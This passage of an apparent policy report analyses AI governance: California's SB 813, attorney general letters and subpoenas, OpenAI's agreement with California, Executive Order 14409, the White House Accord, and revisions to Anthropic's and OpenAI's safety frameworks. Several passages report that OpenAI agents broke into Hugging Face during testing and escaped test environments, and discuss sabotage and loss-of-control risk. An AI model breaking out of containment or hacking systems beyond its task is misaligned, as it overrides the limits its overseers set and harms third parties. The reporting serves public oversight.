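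These objections are convincing against immunity based on a certificate. They are weaker against a defence like Colorado's, which a company could use only if it had looked for the problem and fixed it. If legislators extend that defence to private claims, it still leaves some victims without full redress, so it makes more sense as a limit on penalties than as a bar to compensation. A state can forgo a fine to encourage companies to find their own mistakes, but it is harder to justify limiting an injured person's compensation for the same purpose.

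### Who writes the standard

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told Senate committee staff that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. It may have been right that few bodies had the expertise, but it was asking the legislature to give its own future certificates nearly decisive force in court. The attorney general would have had no power to modify a certifier's plan.

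The industry objected to that version too. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as ISO, and worried that companies would have too little say. A coalition of technology and children's advocacy groups worried instead that the state was handing public authority to private organisations without giving them enough direction.

By July 2026 McNerney had tried a public alternative. The version of the bill in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. Its members would have been two people from companies that develop or use AI, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or their designees. No group would have had a majority,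 and the public would have known who was responsible for a weak standard.

The legislature removed the commission in August, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria for verification organisations, and each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

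OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua, although it belongs to the alliance that opposed them. Large developers have less to fear from demanding standards if they have the staff to help write them. Engineers who know how models fail are often the best people to design a test, so excluding them would probably make the standard worse. But a safe harbour gives their employers a direct financial interest in a test they can pass.

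The EU partly addresses this problem. The Commission checks a harmonised standard before publishing its reference, judges can interpret the standard, and the public can ask to read it. Texas has fewer controls. A company there can base its defence on any "nationally or internationally recognized" risk-management framework instead of the NIST profile, and the statute doesn't specify who must recognise the framework. Until a court decides, a company can choose the least demanding framework it thinks a judge would accept.

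## How regulators use published norms without a new statute

A regulator can press a developer to follow a published norm even if no statute mentions it. This creates a regulatory expectation, meaning conduct that an official treats as normal although no rule requires it. A firm can refuse, but it then has to justify its refusal to an official who may be able to investigate it, delay its plans or buy from a rival.

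Officials create these expectations in five main ways:

- Information requests: an official asks whether a firm has a certain safeguard, and a firm without one has to explain why.
- Approval conditions: an official who could block a transaction agrees not to, in return for commitments.
- Procurement terms: a government buys only from firms that meet a standard.
- Voluntary testing: a firm lets officials examine a model before release. Once its rivals do this, a firm that declines may look as if it has something to hide.
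- Convened pledges: a government gathers several companies and has them sign the same promises.

### Letters and subpoenas from state attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better chatbot safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They were worried about "sycophantic" answers, which flatter users or feed their anger and doubts, and "delusional" answers, which are false or misleading. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists the measures they wanted, including safety tests, staff training, recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and named executives responsible for the problem. They also asked the companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions,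 and to commit to all these measures by 16 January 2026, as MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reported.

The attorneys general asked developers to protect users in distress with methods that many safety frameworks already applied to catastrophic risks, such as testing and outside evaluation. This similarity doesn't prove that the attorneys general took the idea from the companies, because recalls and warnings have a much longer history in consumer protection.

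An attorney general cannot fine a company just for ignoring a letter. The letter that 42 attorneys general sent to AI executives ended with "We respectfully urge you", according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. But the attorneys general pointed out that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states, so the companies knew which laws the states might use. The letter may matter in private lawsuits too. A company that received it cannot easily tell a jury that nobody had warned it, and a company that rejected outside audits may have to explain that decision after someone is hurt.

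Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. To stop the tests in court, a state would have to justify an injunction. The attorneys general instead asked OpenAI to prove safety first, much as the company's own Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a dangerous model.

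OpenAI did slow its training that month, but it gave other reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by advocates who monitor the company's restructuring. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack itself and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It might well have acted the same way if the attorneys general had never written.

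A subpoena is stronger than a letter because a court can enforce it. In October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI with further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks. He said in his announcement that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. Although a subpoena can't make a company adopt a safeguard, it can make the company reveal whether it used the safeguards it had described in public. Bonta sued OpenAI the following month over that kind of discrepancy between described and actual safeguards.

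### California's agreement with OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power over OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed him not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but has a stated public purpose. Bonta's office supervises charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had a similar role because OpenAI is incorporated there.

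In September 2025, while reviewing the plan, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of ChatGPT users. They said that neither OpenAI nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* recounts that they also said safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". Bonta said of the method, "We leave it to them for the how," in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*. An official who leaves the method to the company is likely to end up relying on the company's own policies, as much of the eventual agreement did.

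OpenAI and the office of California Attorney General Bonta signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, provided that OpenAI had told him the truth and nothing important changed. The table lists the main safety commitments. In it, "the committee" is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, and "the company" is the new public benefit corporation.

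| Undertaking | Already OpenAI's policy? | What the agreement added |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | Yes, OpenAI had it on its website | The new company had to adopt it |
| On safety and security, the company's board considers only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | The mission was existing policy, but the company was new | A binding rule in the company's certificate of incorporation |
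| The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models | Yes, since September 2024 | A contract giving the committee a right of approval, with a copy for the attorney general |
| The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | Yes, it "has and will continue to have" this power | Advance notice to the attorney general of any material change |
| OpenAI works to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Yes, it "will continue" to do so | No specific measure |
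| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | No, this was an arrangement for the new structure | Access to safety information that the board receives |
| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | Not described as existing policy | A report at least once a year |
| Senior staff and directors meet the attorney general's office | Not described as existing policy | Quarterly meetings with the company and half-yearly ones with the nonprofit |

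About half of these undertakings were therefore already OpenAI policies. The agreement made them harder to abandon. OpenAI can amend its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement.

The agreement does less to control what OpenAI's safety policies contain. It lets the committee demand more than OpenAI's risk thresholds require, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from changing those thresholds or require it to warn the attorney general first. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy. The promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers would be especially hard to enforce, because almost any measure might satisfy it.

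Jennings obtained similar terms. They required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This was meant to give the nonprofit some independence from the company it controls. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions remained about how the safeguards would work, and that OpenAI did not answer a request for details.

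Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. But the committee had this authority before the agreement, so his testimony doesn't show that the attorneys general caused it to make these requests.

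Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring as a loss for the public, was less reassured. It marked several of the undertakings as met or presumably met, but in September 2026 it found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, had its own staff. It also could not tell whether anyone had told the committee, before the attack on Hugging Face, about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, and the deadline for adding a second was about a month away.

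Bonta can learn more than the advocates can, because he can raise these questions at the quarterly meetings. His office also reserved all its other legal rights when it signed, so the agreement did not prevent him from suing OpenAI a year later.

### Government purchasing

Procurement could be a powerful way to spread a norm, because a developer usually sells governments much the same model as it sells everyone else. If a large buyer insists on a certain test, other customers also benefit. In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, cites this as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can change what the wider market expects.

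That is still mostly a prediction. TechTarget similarly suggests that companies with federal contracts may have to cooperate with the government's voluntary testing of AI models "as an unofficial requirement". Neither source names a developer that changed its safety practices to win a contract.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up that testing arrangement on 2 June 2026. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, officials had 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could:

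- ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- help the government choose those partners, which would use early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

For example, a developer that planned to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September could let the government examine the model from 2 August. The public might get the model later than the banks, since the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners.

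The length of the review was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that releases a model without review therefore breaks no rule in the order. By contrast, a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

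Lawyers nevertheless advised developers to prepare for it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested they consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". If most leading developers take part, a company that doesn't may face questions from customers and officials. In a negligence suit, its rivals' participation would also be evidence that a review was feasible.

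Because the NSA's benchmarks are classified, a jury probably could not learn what level of hacking ability the government considered dangerous. The jury could learn that other companies had submitted their models, but not easily whether the government would have wanted to see the defendant's model. A developer may not know this in advance either, unless it asks.

The framework is also secret, and the administration did not plan to publish it. The White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in August, and those present agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.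 It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of their developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order when Trump signed it (Fortune, 2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions" with broad input, to promote accountability and public trust. Two months later, OpenAI accepted a framework that the public could not read. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

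Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, attacked the arrangement from the other side as a "de facto licensing regime". His criticism would be stronger if officials had punished a developer for releasing a model without review, but Nolan reported no such case. The charge is still hard to refute, because secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether officials merely advise a developer or pressure it to delay a release.

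### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public, and much shorter. Trump signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its terms. Each company promised four layers of control:

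- Internal controls: it monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It also ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team: staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: an independent body assesses whether the controls work.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

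The Accord has no penalties. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an audit or send it to the government, so the directors could receive a damning report that nobody outside the company ever sees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

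Even so, some of the promises are easier to check than those in the 2023 White House pledges, which lacked criteria for deciding whether a company had complied. Whether a company has an independent auditor and a board committee is a yes-or-no question. It is much harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", since each company can choose its own methods.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could make their promises more precise. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between the companies to slow AI development. A joint standard on how to contain a model during tests should be easier to defend than an agreement on when to release one.

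By early December 2026, no signatory appeared to have published an audit under the Accord. This is weak evidence that they had done nothing, because they never promised to publish audits and many developers already had internal safety teams when they signed.

### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

The signatories themselves wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A pledge can lead to a statute by showing legislators what companies will accept, or replace one if officials treat the promise as a reason not to legislate.

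In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is the best candidate for codifying the Accord's principles. Crowell & Moring observe that the bill shares many of them, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. But its sponsors had introduced the bill by early August, almost two months before the Accord, so they can't have taken those ideas from the Accord.

Later changes to the bill would be better evidence of the Accord's influence, but a report of such changes does not suggest that the Accord inspired them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays the report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. These changes go well beyond the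 Accord, and Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them.

Congress remained interested in AI safety after the Accord. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month and have signalled that they will examine how companies disclose safety incidents. Congress had passed no statute based on the Accord by December, but two months that included an election is too short a period to draw conclusions from. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

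The executive branch has treated the Accord more like a substitute for law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the day's announcements as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency has its own inquiry into several of the companies that signed the Accord.

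The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter reportedly covers both standards for models and overregulation, according to a second-hand account in the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, *The Task Force Is Real*. If that is right, the Force could recommend writing the four layers into law or cite them as proof that no law is needed.

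The Justice Department has given a clearer sign of the administration's preference. On 5 November it announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's duties include advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an earlier Justice Department group on AI, formed in January 2026, a month after Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. If the administration saw the Accord as a step towards binding duties, it would have less reason to challenge the laws of states that already impose them.

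None of this proves that Congress would have acted sooner without the Accord. Congress often fails to pass technology laws for unrelated reasons, and three years after the Biden administration obtained its own voluntary pledges, Congress had not turned those into a statute either. The Seoul commitments became the basis for legal duties in California. The state's legislature had not negotiated them and did not need the federal government's agreement to go further.

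State attorneys general evidently think expectations are not enough. In September 2026, while Bonta was investigating OpenAI, he and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately.

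## Why norms persist or weaken

Part of a safety norm can persist after another part is abandoned. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but the policy is still in force, and California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish something similar.

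### Testing whether a norm has persisted

A norm persists in full if it passes three tests:

- Text: the document is still published and in force.
- Strictness: it still demands at least as much as before.
- Reliance: legislators, regulators or judges still use it.

A norm can pass one test and fail another, as these examples show.

| Norm | Text | Strictness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In force, in its ninth version | Lower on pausing, higher on reporting | SB 53 requires a framework, but no pause |
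| ISO/IEC 42001 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower, since Colorado repealed a defence based on it |
| President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Revoked | Nothing left | SB 53 uses the same computing threshold |

Biden's order required developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California's legislature still used the same figure that year to define a frontier developer.

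An official norm can disappear as soon as the government changes. A company's own norm is less exposed to elections, but the company can change it without asking anyone outside. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

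### Anthropic's pause commitment, before and after

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise to hold back any model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. But the earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

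Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them. Stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. What remains of the promise to delay depends on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
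- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models. Three of the competitors publish convincing evidence that theirs are safe, and the fourth publishes nothing. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. The first doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead, and the second doesn't because, without evidence from the fourth company, Anthropic can't show that all its competitors are careful.

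Williams and Freund note that the default has also changed. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often, because it now keeps the weaker safeguards in that case instead of the strict ones.

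Anthropic still paused after it had removed its commitment to do so. In April 2026, it added to its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and in the July version it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the six-week delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than at any time when it had promised to pause, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

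### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A pause based on such evidence might not have persuaded governments or competitors to act, especially as politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic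 might also have been unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that described the highest level of security for models as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, quotes him as evidence that companies should not judge themselves. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient,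 because investors who fund huge training runs won't tolerate lost returns.

Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but she concludes that governments should set minimum standards for everyone. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A report that admits a high risk and still defends releasing the model will attract much less attention.

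Even so, Williams and Freund viewed the new version more favourably after reading it closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover unreleased models as well if those models pose significant additional risks.

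Anthropic's argument about competition is convincing against a promise to stop for years, but weaker against less demanding promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing the most capable models, both of which Williams and Freund suggest. Anthropic could keep those even if no competitor copied them. The six-week delay in November suggests that it could also have kept a promise to pause briefly. And if the old policy gave the company a reason to misjudge its models, an obvious remedy was to have someone else judge them. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

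### Moving the threshold

A company can also weaken a duty by changing what triggers it. Under Anthropic's previous policy, a model would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to set out an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold.

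The timing looks bad, but Anthropic still had reporting to do. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its stronger models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 with the February decision. However, it no longer had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

A model crosses the replacement threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In July it narrowed the meaning again. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old rate, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though researchers are moving twice as fast as they otherwise would.

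The July definition of the threshold makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. But the definition of "highly capable" now depends on the same threshold. Defining the threshold more narrowly therefore also postpones when outside review becomes compulsory and when both promises to delay take effect, even though Anthropic did not edit those clauses.

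Small changes can matter too. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it began applying that standard to its models the same month. It explained that the dangers in question came mainly from many users getting access to an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but anyone who checked only whether the company met its standard would have missed that the standard had become easier to meet.

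### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. The company scored a model's risk of each kind on a four-step scale, before and after safeguards, and used the second score to decide whether it could release the model.

In its revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels. It stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards and instead asked whether the safeguards were sufficient. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with some forms of autonomy, into a research category that doesn't automatically require safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it would address that risk through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The revision was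 not weaker in every respect, since it introduced reports on how well the safeguards work.

The new clause about competitors attracted the most criticism. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

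These conditions make OpenAI's clause more demanding than it might first appear. The public acknowledgement is especially useful because it would give regulators and competitors a definite date and decision to examine. OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions are met. If two companies with clauses like this each wait for the other to lower its standards, neither clause does any harm. But if a third company lowers its standards, both clauses may take effect at once.

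### A two-firm example

A simple model shows why companies that would prefer strict norms might still abandon them. In it, firms A and B each follow a costly safety norm and can keep or drop it.

| | B keeps the norm | B drops the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops the norm | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B keeps the norm, firm A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the norm, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the norm is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Economists call this a dominant strategy. Both firms therefore drop the norm and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

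Now suppose that a firm that drops the norm faces an expected penalty of 1.5, such as a penalty of 15 with a one in ten chance of having to pay it. If B keeps the norm, A gets

4 − 1.5 = 2.5

by dropping it, which is less than 3. If B drops the norm, A gets

2 − 1.5 = 0.5

which is less than 1. Keeping the norm is now dominant, and each firm gets 3 without paying anything. Any expected penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

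California's SB 53 does not create such a penalty for a firm that openly revises its framework before it changes its practice.

The model leaves out time. If the firms face the same choice each year, and B drops the norm for good the year after A does, then over three years A gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 by dropping the norm at the start and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by keeping it. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival does can therefore help preserve a norm, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. The threat fails if a firm thinks one more year will give it a permanent lead, because it then has no reason to worry about what its rival does later.

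The model's numbers also cover only the two firms, although the public may lose far more than they do if both drop the norm. The model assumes that the norm is worth keeping, but in reality a penalty can keep companies using a test that no longer detects the danger.

### What helps to preserve a norm

Keeping a norm may also bring a benefit that the two-firm example leaves out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, if keeping the norm attracted staff and customers worth more than 1, neither firm would need the threat of a penalty to keep it.

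Amodei offers no figures, and his company benefits from the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters for recruiting. Staff pressure also did not prevent version 3.0. Such pressure probably works better for practices that recruits can easily recognise than for the definition of a threshold.

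Peers can preserve a norm by copying it, because a company that drops a common practice stands out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have adopted one. But companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund fear that others will cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to do so without adopting the Risk Reports that came with it.

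Critics can object to a weakened commitment only if they notice it. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of the revisions. It offers none for version 3.0, which replaced nearly everything, and the changelog entry only describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation. Readers had to rely on outsiders such as GovAI and the Midas Project, which runs a public tracker of changes to companies' policies. Anthropic's disclosure of changes has since improved somewhat. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, beginning with two revised thresholds.

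Public grading may partly replace binding promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal, due by 1 January 2027, of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026. This is evidence that a company can take a goal seriously even if it is not a "hard commitment", though Anthropic chose both the goal and how to judge whether it was met.

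A superseded version can also remain useful in court. Adam Raine's parents use OpenAI's older rules on self-harm to argue that a stricter safeguard was feasible. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the victims could likewise use version 2 to show that the company had once thought it reasonable to stop until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic would reply with its published reasons for the change. The old text would not decide the case, but the prospect of defending the change before a jury gives a company some reason not to make it lightly.

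### Whether law stabilises a norm or lowers it to the minimum

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, maps the company's practice to the rules in California and the EU. It is a good test of how law affects a voluntary norm, because the law requires some of what OpenAI had already promised, omits some, and also requires something the company had dropped.

Capability thresholds are now fairly secure. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, both require developers to define them. OpenAI can still move a threshold but can't go back to having none.

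The rule that a model rated "High" must have adequate safeguards before release is less secure, because SB 53 contains no such rule. If OpenAI deleted the rule and published its reasons, California would have little basis for objecting. The EU Code gives the rule more support, since signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves. Anthropic also signed the Code, so it still has a condition for stopping, even though it removed its general commitment to stop from its own policy.

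Persuasion is the clearest case of the law raising a company's standard. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later, the Code named harmful manipulation as one of four catastrophic risks that need special attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A framework that maps OpenAI's practice to the Code has to cover manipulation again.

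The law sets a minimum, which may be higher or lower than what a company had promised. The danger is that a company will write one document to meet the minimum and keep its stricter promises in another, which the duty to comply may not cover. Anthropic has already separated its documents in this way, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that the framework contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

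Anthropic says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the worst risks and not grow with every new legal requirement. The policy and Anthropic's framework under SB 53 also define catastrophic risk differently. These are sensible reasons for having two documents, but they don't explain why the one with legal force is weaker. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the policy, it could argue that it had still followed its SB 53 framework. But a misleading statement about the policy could violate the older law on deception.

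OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could either reinforce or weaken the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI treats the Preparedness Framework as part of the new document, those promises become enforceable in California for as long as they remain in the text. If it treats the new document as a complete statement of its legal duties, the Preparedness Framework becomes easier to change or ignore. No court appears to have decided which of its own documents a company is legally required to follow.

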